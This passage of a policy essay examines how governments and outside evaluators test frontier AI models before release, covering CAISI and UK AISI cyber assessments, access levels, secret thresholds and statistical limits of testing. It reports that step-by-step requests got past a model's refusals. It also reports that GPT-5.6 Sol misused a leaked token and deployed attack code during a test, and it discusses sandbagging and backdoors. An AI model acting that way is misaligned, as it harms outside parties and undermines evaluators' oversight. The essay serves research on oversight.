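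The last two rows show why a government tester should write some of its own questions. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on public problems but fell 36 points behind on PortBench, whose problems CAISI had kept private. Its training data may have included some of the public problems, though PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The developer had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

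CAISI's tests of the safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, which CAISI tried with and without publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks, without an openly malicious purpose. A regulator that had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

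CAISI states several limits to its testing. It did not test the developer's own online service, which might behave differently. It tested only whether the model's refusals held up against prompts, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove the refusals altogether. Its biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

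The assessment took 22 days from the model's release, and CAISI's summary page (2026) dates its publication to 17 July, nine days later. A test this broad would fit into the hypothetical developer's four weeks but leave little time for repairs and a retest.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

A week after that publication, UK AISI and CAISI reported on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, a step that could not be reversed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the testers finished before the weights were due to be published.

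The testers used ExploitBench and a practice network called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's systems with about 20 machines. An attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They gave the model a foothold in the network and let it make ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests had done so six and seven times. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

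The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Their practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, which left more uncertainty about its overall cyber ability. The older model, GLM-5.2, scores 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own. The difference is small, but if a regulator set a threshold between the two figures, the model would be above it in one report and below it in the other.

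The result also shows that a rule that looks clear can be hard to apply. One of the sample rules for the invented model would have the regulator request a delay after two successes in 20 attempts with the safeguards on, unless a model already on the market could do the same. Kimi K3 succeeded at that rate with its safeguards on, since they did not stop it from trying. It is unclear whether the exception applies. Four closed models that were already public had also completed the attack, but the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models. A criminal might get help from Kimi K3 that the public versions of stronger models would refuse to give, so comparing raw ability could understate the marginal risk.

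The regulator cannot learn from the practice network or the puzzles whether the invented model could break into a well-defended bank. UK AISI had the same difficulty in April with Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI reported a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that UK AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

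### Three arrangements

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a new process alongside the civilian one. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build classified benchmarks for cyber abilities. The NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The benchmarks set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.

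The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who receive the model after the government's window of up to 30 days. Public release can come after that. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The framework was finished but still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to the document.

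British testing also depends on developers' consent, but it has no fixed window or official threshold. UK AISI makes its own arrangements with developers and publishes some of its findings about named models.

In the EU, the AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk (the law's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

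These enforcement powers are only four months old, too new to judge by results. They are also less suited to the period before release, because the act requires developers to test the most capable models but doesn't require the Commission's approval before releasing them.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order and voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Binding law |
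| Who tests | Security agencies for classified cyber tests; CAISSI for unclassified ones | UK AISI | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Whatever the developer agrees to | No government test required |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order | No penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
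| Criteria | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | No official threshold | Grounds for an evaluation stated in the law |

### Secret or public criteria

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Details of the tests may also reveal which attacks the government fears most and which of its systems it has not yet repaired. In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA, citing the risks that adversaries steal American technology or that hostile states tamper with models by poisoning their data.

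These reasons apply most strongly to the questions and the detailed results, and much less to the threshold. An attacker would learn very little from a published threshold such as "the model can build a complete working attack on a current browser", but developers would know whether to expect a review, and others could check whether the government treats competitors alike. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which an administration secretly accepts one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and turns down the other's. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders could not rule it out under an unpublished framework.

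Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their benchmarks classified but publish a screening criterion, based on computing power or capability, so developers can tell whether they face a review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures of this kind, such as processor speed. In August 2026, a US Senate letter asked the administration to provide its standards in an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

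CAISI's own practice supports this division. PortBench is secret, but anyone can read what it measures and how each model scored. However, a developer can tune a model to stay just below a published threshold. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the right to review a model below the threshold, provided it gives its reasons.

### Security agency or standards body

The NSA knows how real attackers work, has secure facilities and can compare a model with tools unknown to the public. This helps it judge marginal risk. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a use for the abilities it is testing. Three days after the executive order, the president signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants a model for its own work may judge it differently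 from one whose only job is to protect the public.

A standards body such as NIST can work openly with researchers and test for more than cyberattacks, but its capacity is limited. ABC News puts the budget of NIST's testing centre at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. Budd asked for both kinds of body to work together and for the civilian centre to publish as much of its research as possible.

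The Federation of American Scientists objects that the executive order has the NSA help write the classified standard and then lets the agency's director decide which models meet it. Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues in the federation's memo that no outside party with technical knowledge can catch errors in the standard or the director's decisions. Designating a harmless model by mistake would delay it and waste the government's effort, while missing a dangerous one would allow its release without safeguards. Developers also can't see whether the agency applies the same standard to their competitors, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

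Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit institutes that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute are examples. Their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the full plan.

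1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or remains undetermined. The report includes the methods and the limits.
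5. The NSA director makes the final decision with that report in hand.

The plan borrows from FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors check a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each later year. Even the lowest figure, $20 million, is twice the civilian centre's current budget.

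The plan would make technical mistakes harder to overlook or bury, because the director would have to accept or overrule a written finding. The "undetermined" verdict is also useful, since testers who can only pass or fail a model may feel pressed to guess. But the research centres would test against a standard the NSA had helped write, so they could not fix a badly chosen threshold. They would be independent of developers but would still depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their reports would stay classified, so the public would be no better informed.

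Liu's second recommendation, which addresses part of that problem, is for NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The memo cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, founded in 2021, which never published clear conditions for membership and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. A small water utility might need early access to a frontier model more than a large software company does, but without published criteria it would have no way of knowing how to apply.

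### Voluntary or compulsory access

A voluntary scheme can begin without new legislation, and a developer that wants the test to succeed may share more than a law would require. But the scheme can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in the American scheme: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, which gives them a reason not to participate.

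Government pressure can fill the first gap. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on a use of export control laws that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented, and it put such pressure on every developer. But a developer that agrees to a test under that pressure lacks the protections of a compulsory system, such as published duties and a right of appeal.

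The US government would need statutory authority to require developers to get clearance before release. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement in the June order, which claims no authority to do so, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Congress could set the criteria and time limits by statute, and a developer that refused a test would then gain no advantage over one that agreed.

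Mandatory testing still requires enough staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If the centre were short-staffed, a model might therefore be released before its evaluation was finished, and to an outsider this would look much like a pass.

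If the model instead had to stay off the market until the testers finished, the developer and its customers would bear the burden of any testing delays. A fixed period with one short extension, as in the sample rules for the invented model, divides that burden between the two sides. The public record should then state whether the testers finished.

A regulator without a statute should make its voluntary agreement as close as possible to a compulsory system, with the same terms for every developer, a minimum testing period and a right to publish. It should also announce when a developer declines, so that the public has some information even when the regulator gets no model.

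### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. Budd wrote to the White House about the reported pause on 26 June and pointed out that CAISI had published warnings to companies about security flaws in Chinese models.

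The halt was partial. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, and NIST's list of the centre's news also includes new guidance on testing methods and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. These evaluations all concern Chinese models. CAISI published Mythos Preview's score of 57.2% on ExploitBench only as a comparison in a report about a competitor. It published no comparable report on an American model, even though American models were the most capable.

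CAISI's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In his August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment has chapters on capability, cyber skills, security and safeguards, but none on censorship.

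Outsiders can look for this kind of failure without seeing secret documents by comparing what a testing body publishes now with what it published before. Another sign, reported in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Any one of these changes may have an innocent reason, so a testing body should explain each change when it makes it.

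### The dispute over British access

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn to withhold new models from UK AISI, *Politico* reported on 24 September. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers.

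Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered these models and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The security argument has some merit, because every additional body that holds an unreleased model is another place someone could steal it from. But the policy also kept the models from a testing body with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, shortly after the two had worked together on Kimi K3. If both had tested at once, they could have divided the work or checked each other's results. Testing in sequence takes up the weeks before release, so the second tester may get the model too late to influence the safeguards.

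The administration dropped the request within weeks. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That access depended on an American framework that was unpublished, so Britain could not check whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Conner still listed this as an open question two days after the *Telegraph*'s report.

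On 28 September, during the dispute, UK AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, but at least in this case it still published a finding unwelcome to one of them.

### Testers who answer to the White House

CAISI had three leaders in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael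 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story, based on accounts from two former government officials, that the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. Critics in the story fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

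Both outcomes are possible at once. But Cairncross's office also asked developers to withhold their models from UK AISI, and the executive order gives him a say in which models count as covered. If the reported plan goes ahead, one official will help decide which models need a test, influence who else may test them and supervise the testers. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it leaves no document showing who instructed whom.

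Political pressure on a test result is hard to prove from outside, but a testing body can make it easier to detect. The testers can sign and date their findings before anyone outside the team reads them, then log every later change and who requested it. They can also publish by a fixed date unless a named official gives written reasons for withholding the report. A minister can still overrule the testers, and may have good grounds, but has to do so publicly and without changing their findings.

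## The access outside evaluators need

CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and test it however it liked because the developer had published the weights. With a closed model, evaluators can examine only what the developer gives them access to, and even testers under no political pressure will miss dangers outside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

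Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product with its filters on, and request limits may keep them from running enough trials. Their findings also come only after attackers have access to the model.

### How deep the access to the model goes

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model requests and read its outputs, as any customer can. Before release, a developer can give evaluators much more access without showing them the model's internals. It can provide versions saved at different points in training and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests. It can also show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and let evaluators switch off the filters. With this access, testers of the invented cyber model could tell whether it failed to break into the practice network because it lacked the skill or because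 it refused.

Black-box testing misses a lot because nobody can try every possible input, and what it finds depends on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Charnock and colleagues call it unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Rare failures also take many attempts to find. If a model complies with a malicious request once in 10,000 times, an evaluator has to send the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

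Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to a model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. In the example above, these could show how likely a reply is to begin with agreement instead of a refusal, without thousands of repetitions, but only if the evaluator knows which words to look for. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. This can bring out abilities that prompting does not, so it gives a better idea of the most an attacker could achieve. But the evaluator still sees only the parts the developer has chosen to expose, and a hidden behaviour may not show up in them.

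White-box access covers everything, including activations (the values inside the model as it runs) and gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output). Evaluators can use gradients to calculate which inputs are likely to cause problems. They can also alter the model's internal state directly, or build a probe to look for internal patterns associated with lying. These techniques may expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes this warning to argue for giving EU testers access to model weights.

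The evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model. The techniques should carry over, since they don't depend on who holds the weights, but nobody has shown how much they would add at a frontier developer. White-box access also leaves out the software around the model. An evaluator who doesn't know which tools the finished product will have can still misjudge what the model will do, even with full access to its internals.

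### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four kinds: training data, the setup of the released product, the developer's own evaluations, and the safeguards. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For the cyber model's training data, the developer might only list the sensitive topics included, or it might let evaluators search the data for working attack code.

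The difference matters most for the developer's own evaluations. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. From this, METR could learn that OpenAI knew of no conflict, but not whether the internal tests were any good. Full transcripts can show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a broken test or the model recognising that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised that last possibility about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

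In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, repair ones that fail or repeat a surprising result. A longer period allows all of this but also gives the developer more time to change the model before release. One sensible response is to give evaluators both early versions and the final candidates for launch, as OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) it did for outside assessors of o3.

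More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. If a developer gives evaluators only a week, access to log-probabilities will help because it reduces the number of trials they need, but they probably won't have time to read a thousand pages of documents. But even with the full training data, an evaluator restricted to black-box testing would find some backdoors very hard to detect.

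### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds all activations and gradients, free choice of training objective, and direct access to the filters |
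| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | Adds contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
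| Proposed for | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the test results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

They understate the information in AL1 by calling it minimal. It includes the filters' design and performance figures, which they rank a step above minimal in their own taxonomy. They also say that developers need not choose the same level for every part. The invented cyber model seems to need AL2, because its ability to find flaws has risen sharply. The developer's case for release depends heavily on one filter, so a regulator should also ask for direct (AL3) access to that filter.

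### What evaluators have received

Developers have often given outside evaluators less access than AL1 asks for. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, at most a quarter of AL1's 20 business days. They knew of no frontier developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days or disclosed more about training data than AL1 asks for.

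Evaluators have had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. METR had access to GPT-5's chain of thought and more time with the model than it had with earlier ones. Some developers had already offered log-probabilities or fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so it is hard to argue that either is too dangerous for a vetted evaluator.

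In July 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber filters off and with live internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). This was deep access by black-box standards, but the model was already on sale, so the test could not affect the launch.

### What the EU code and AEF-1 require

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise "appropriate" measures. The code, as reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines these as measures suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

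The code defines its lowest standard, best practice, as whatever developers accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce the risk. This is a weakness, because an industry that gave all outside evaluators a week of access could come to treat a week as good enough. However, the code's opening principles say that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the access levels to the code's standards correctly, the code would often call for AL2.

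Under the code, evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and the chain of thought. They should also get relevant training data, past results, computing power and engineering support. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement for most evaluations. A developer that allows less time would not automatically be in breach, but would have to explain why its case is different.

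The code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already found acceptable. A developer is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator should ask to see the call and the replies, because qualified evaluators may exist but have found the offer unattractive.

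Signatories of the code choose their own outside evaluators. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute welcomed draft rules that would go further for the European Commission's own evaluations, allowing every level of access that the developer's employees have.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for a single independent evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them:

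- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended querying and ideally the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

How much access evaluators need depends on the question they are trying to answer. Open-ended querying may be enough to find out whether a customer can prompt the cyber model into carrying out an attack, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model is hiding its skill.

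Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes evaluators can get adequate access. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. In the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. A wealthy evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits has a milder form of this problem, because the developer can stop renewing them.

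### Developers' objections and the proposed remedies

Developers' most serious objection is that outsiders could leak their secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct part of the model or even its weights. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

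The most practical remedy is a controlled interface that lets evaluators use grey-box or white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers already provide log-probabilities and fine-tuning this way. They could add activations and gradients, or have evaluators work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as inspectors in other industries do. Either arrangement could expose the evaluator's unpublished test questions, because they pass through the developer's machines. The EU code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing test runs without the evaluator's permission.

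Cryptographic tools could in principle protect both evaluators and developers, but they are not yet practical for routine use on frontier models. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment that lets an evaluator run tests without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the tests, but it requires all parties to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a test result without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

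A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model to attack someone. Honest evaluators can cause security incidents too, as they did in July 2026. OpenAI reports that during the UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services, and put attack code on a server reachable from the internet. UK AISI had not told the agents how they could use their internet connection. UK AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. In tests by the security firm Irregular, a configuration mistake connected an environment that was meant to be sealed to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

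OpenAI responded by reviewing how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, and how it agrees on monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. The review is reasonable, but both incidents happened with black-box access, so withholding log-probabilities or activations would not have prevented them. A regulator should check that any new terms cover how the test environment is sealed and do not just limit what evaluators can see.

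Vetting and contracts address both leaks and misuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which mainly covers evaluators who work inside a company, recommends an agreement on access rights, information security, independence and legal protection. It suggests company-managed devices, background checks and activity logs, but warns that an assessment loses credibility if the developer controls the evaluators' notes too tightly.

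Non-disclosure agreements are common, but the AI industry has no standard contract. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear energy, which has recognised international guidelines. Work on a common approach has begun. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draw on three workshops in late 2025 that included staff from frontier developers.

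All these protections take staff time, and the people who could set them up may be busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", which is vague enough to let a developer refuse when its staff are busy. For the largest developers, staff time is the weakest objection, because one coordinator costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

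The concern about delay is harder to dismiss. An evaluation of 20 business days would take up all four weeks the hypothetical developer had. The developer should therefore have brought in evaluators when its staff first noticed the model's skill, given them an early version, and kept the last days for checking the final one. Testing can also continue between launches. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to a single release.

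Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Those assessments are weaker support than they seem, because they involve limited access on terms the companies helped set. The narrower claim that developers could provide AL2 today is more convincing, because they have already provided most of its parts to someone.

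### What the report should disclose

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that evaluators increasingly need to disclose the system they tested, its tools and surrounding software, their methods for drawing out its abilities, their resources, and their checks on the results. Readers also need to know about money. As Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes, many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. The EU code requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, but its definition doesn't say what share of their income would count. A report on the cyber model should therefore state:

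- **Version:** which versions the evaluators tested, and whether the developer changed the model afterwards
- **Depth:** which internals they could see, and which filters were on
- **Information:** what the developer told them, and which parts they could check
- **Time:** the dates of access, any interruptions, and limits on requests or computing power
- **Refusals:** what they asked for and did not get
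- **Payment:** who paid, how much, what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, and any free credits
- **Test data:** whether the developer stored or analysed the test runs
- **Publication:** whether the evaluator could publish without permission, who saw the draft, and what they asked to change or remove

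## Judging what a test result shows

Suppose the testers of the hypothetical cyber model had all the access they asked for. They report that the model failed to break into the practice network in 20 attempts and conclude that it "poses little cyber risk". Before an official applies an if-then rule to that conclusion, someone has to work out how strongly the 20 failures support it.

### Matching the claim to the test

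*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), recommends asking three questions of any claim about AI: what exactly the claim is, what the testers measured, and whether the measurement supports the claim. A score that is good evidence for a narrow claim can be poor evidence for a broader one.

The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. Some developers have cited high scores on it as proof of scientific reasoning. The brief compares the test with three possible claims.

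- A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- It only partly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions across specialised sciences, because GPQA has no medicine, no engineering and no open-ended questions.
- It gives little support to the claim that a model can reason in general. For that, the developer would need results on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and agreement with other established tests.

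Salaudeen and colleagues call these ratings subjective, so another assessor might assign different ones. They also distinguish things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. The invented report jumps from a measurable result, breaking into a particular practice network, to a claim about "cyber risk", which is abstract and also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves.

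The brief uses five kinds of validity to check whether a test and a claim match. The last column applies them to the cyber model.

| Validity | What it asks | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Did the testers try phishing and stolen passwords, or only one route into one network? |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with a standard already known to be sound? | Do models that do well here also do well in exercises used to assess professional hackers? |
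| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | Did the model fail because it lacked the skill, or because it refused? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would it hold on a network with a different layout, or with staff watching for intruders? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Will hospitals take "little cyber risk" as a reason to put off repairs? |

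The authors want developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before anyone uses a model in a critical field such as healthcare. A regulator could ask for that statement before the developer sees the scores, because it is tempting to widen a claim after a good result.

### The validity case

An official who uses the three questions to find a bad match still has to act on it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a Validity Case. It sets out each claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the uses they justify, and what would make the regulator withdraw its permission.

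They designed it for AI systems that judge people. In their example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The model's accuracy supports only its predictions of who will stay, and only for people like those the company hired before. It provides no evidence about anyone's character or about whether automatic rejection would improve recruitment.

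The paper gives four possible findings, each with its own response, and they transfer easily to the cyber model.

- **The claim has no clear meaning.** "Little cyber risk" names no attacker and no target, so the regulator sends it back for rewriting.
- **The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak.** The testers run more trials, or the developer makes a narrower claim.
- **The evidence supports a limited use.** If the tests covered only the version for vetted security teams, the regulator accepts a release to those teams and nobody else.
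- **The evidence contradicts the claim, or an assumption turns out to be false.** If the testers learn that a filter was on when they thought it was off, the regulator stops relying on the result and reopens any decision based on it.

Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging everything into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious gap on another. They also admit that nobody has yet shown that their procedure leads to better decisions, and that a completed template does not provide assurance by itself. I expect the second finding to be the most common in a four-week test, and it is also where some arithmetic helps most.

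### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that succeeds in 3% of its attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97 to the power of 100). After 100 failures in 100 trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. If the trials are independent, dividing three by the number of trials gives a close estimate of this upper bound. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a success to get it below 0.1%. The 20 failures in the invented report are consistent with a success rate as high as about 14%.

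Very low failure rates still matter when many people use a model. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, a million attempts will produce about 100 failures, but a test of 3,000 attempts has about a three in four chance of finding none. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

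Trials are often less independent than they look. Testers who make a hundred attempts on one practice network learn a lot about that network but little about others. If every attempt fails and a broken tool caused the first failure, it probably caused the rest too. The report should state how many different tasks the testers used and how many times they ran each one.

Chance also affects the sample rule for the cyber model. Under that rule, the regulator asks for a delay if the model breaks in at least twice in 20 attempts. The table shows how often the rule would trigger a delay, compared with a version that has the same 10% cut-off but uses 100 attempts.

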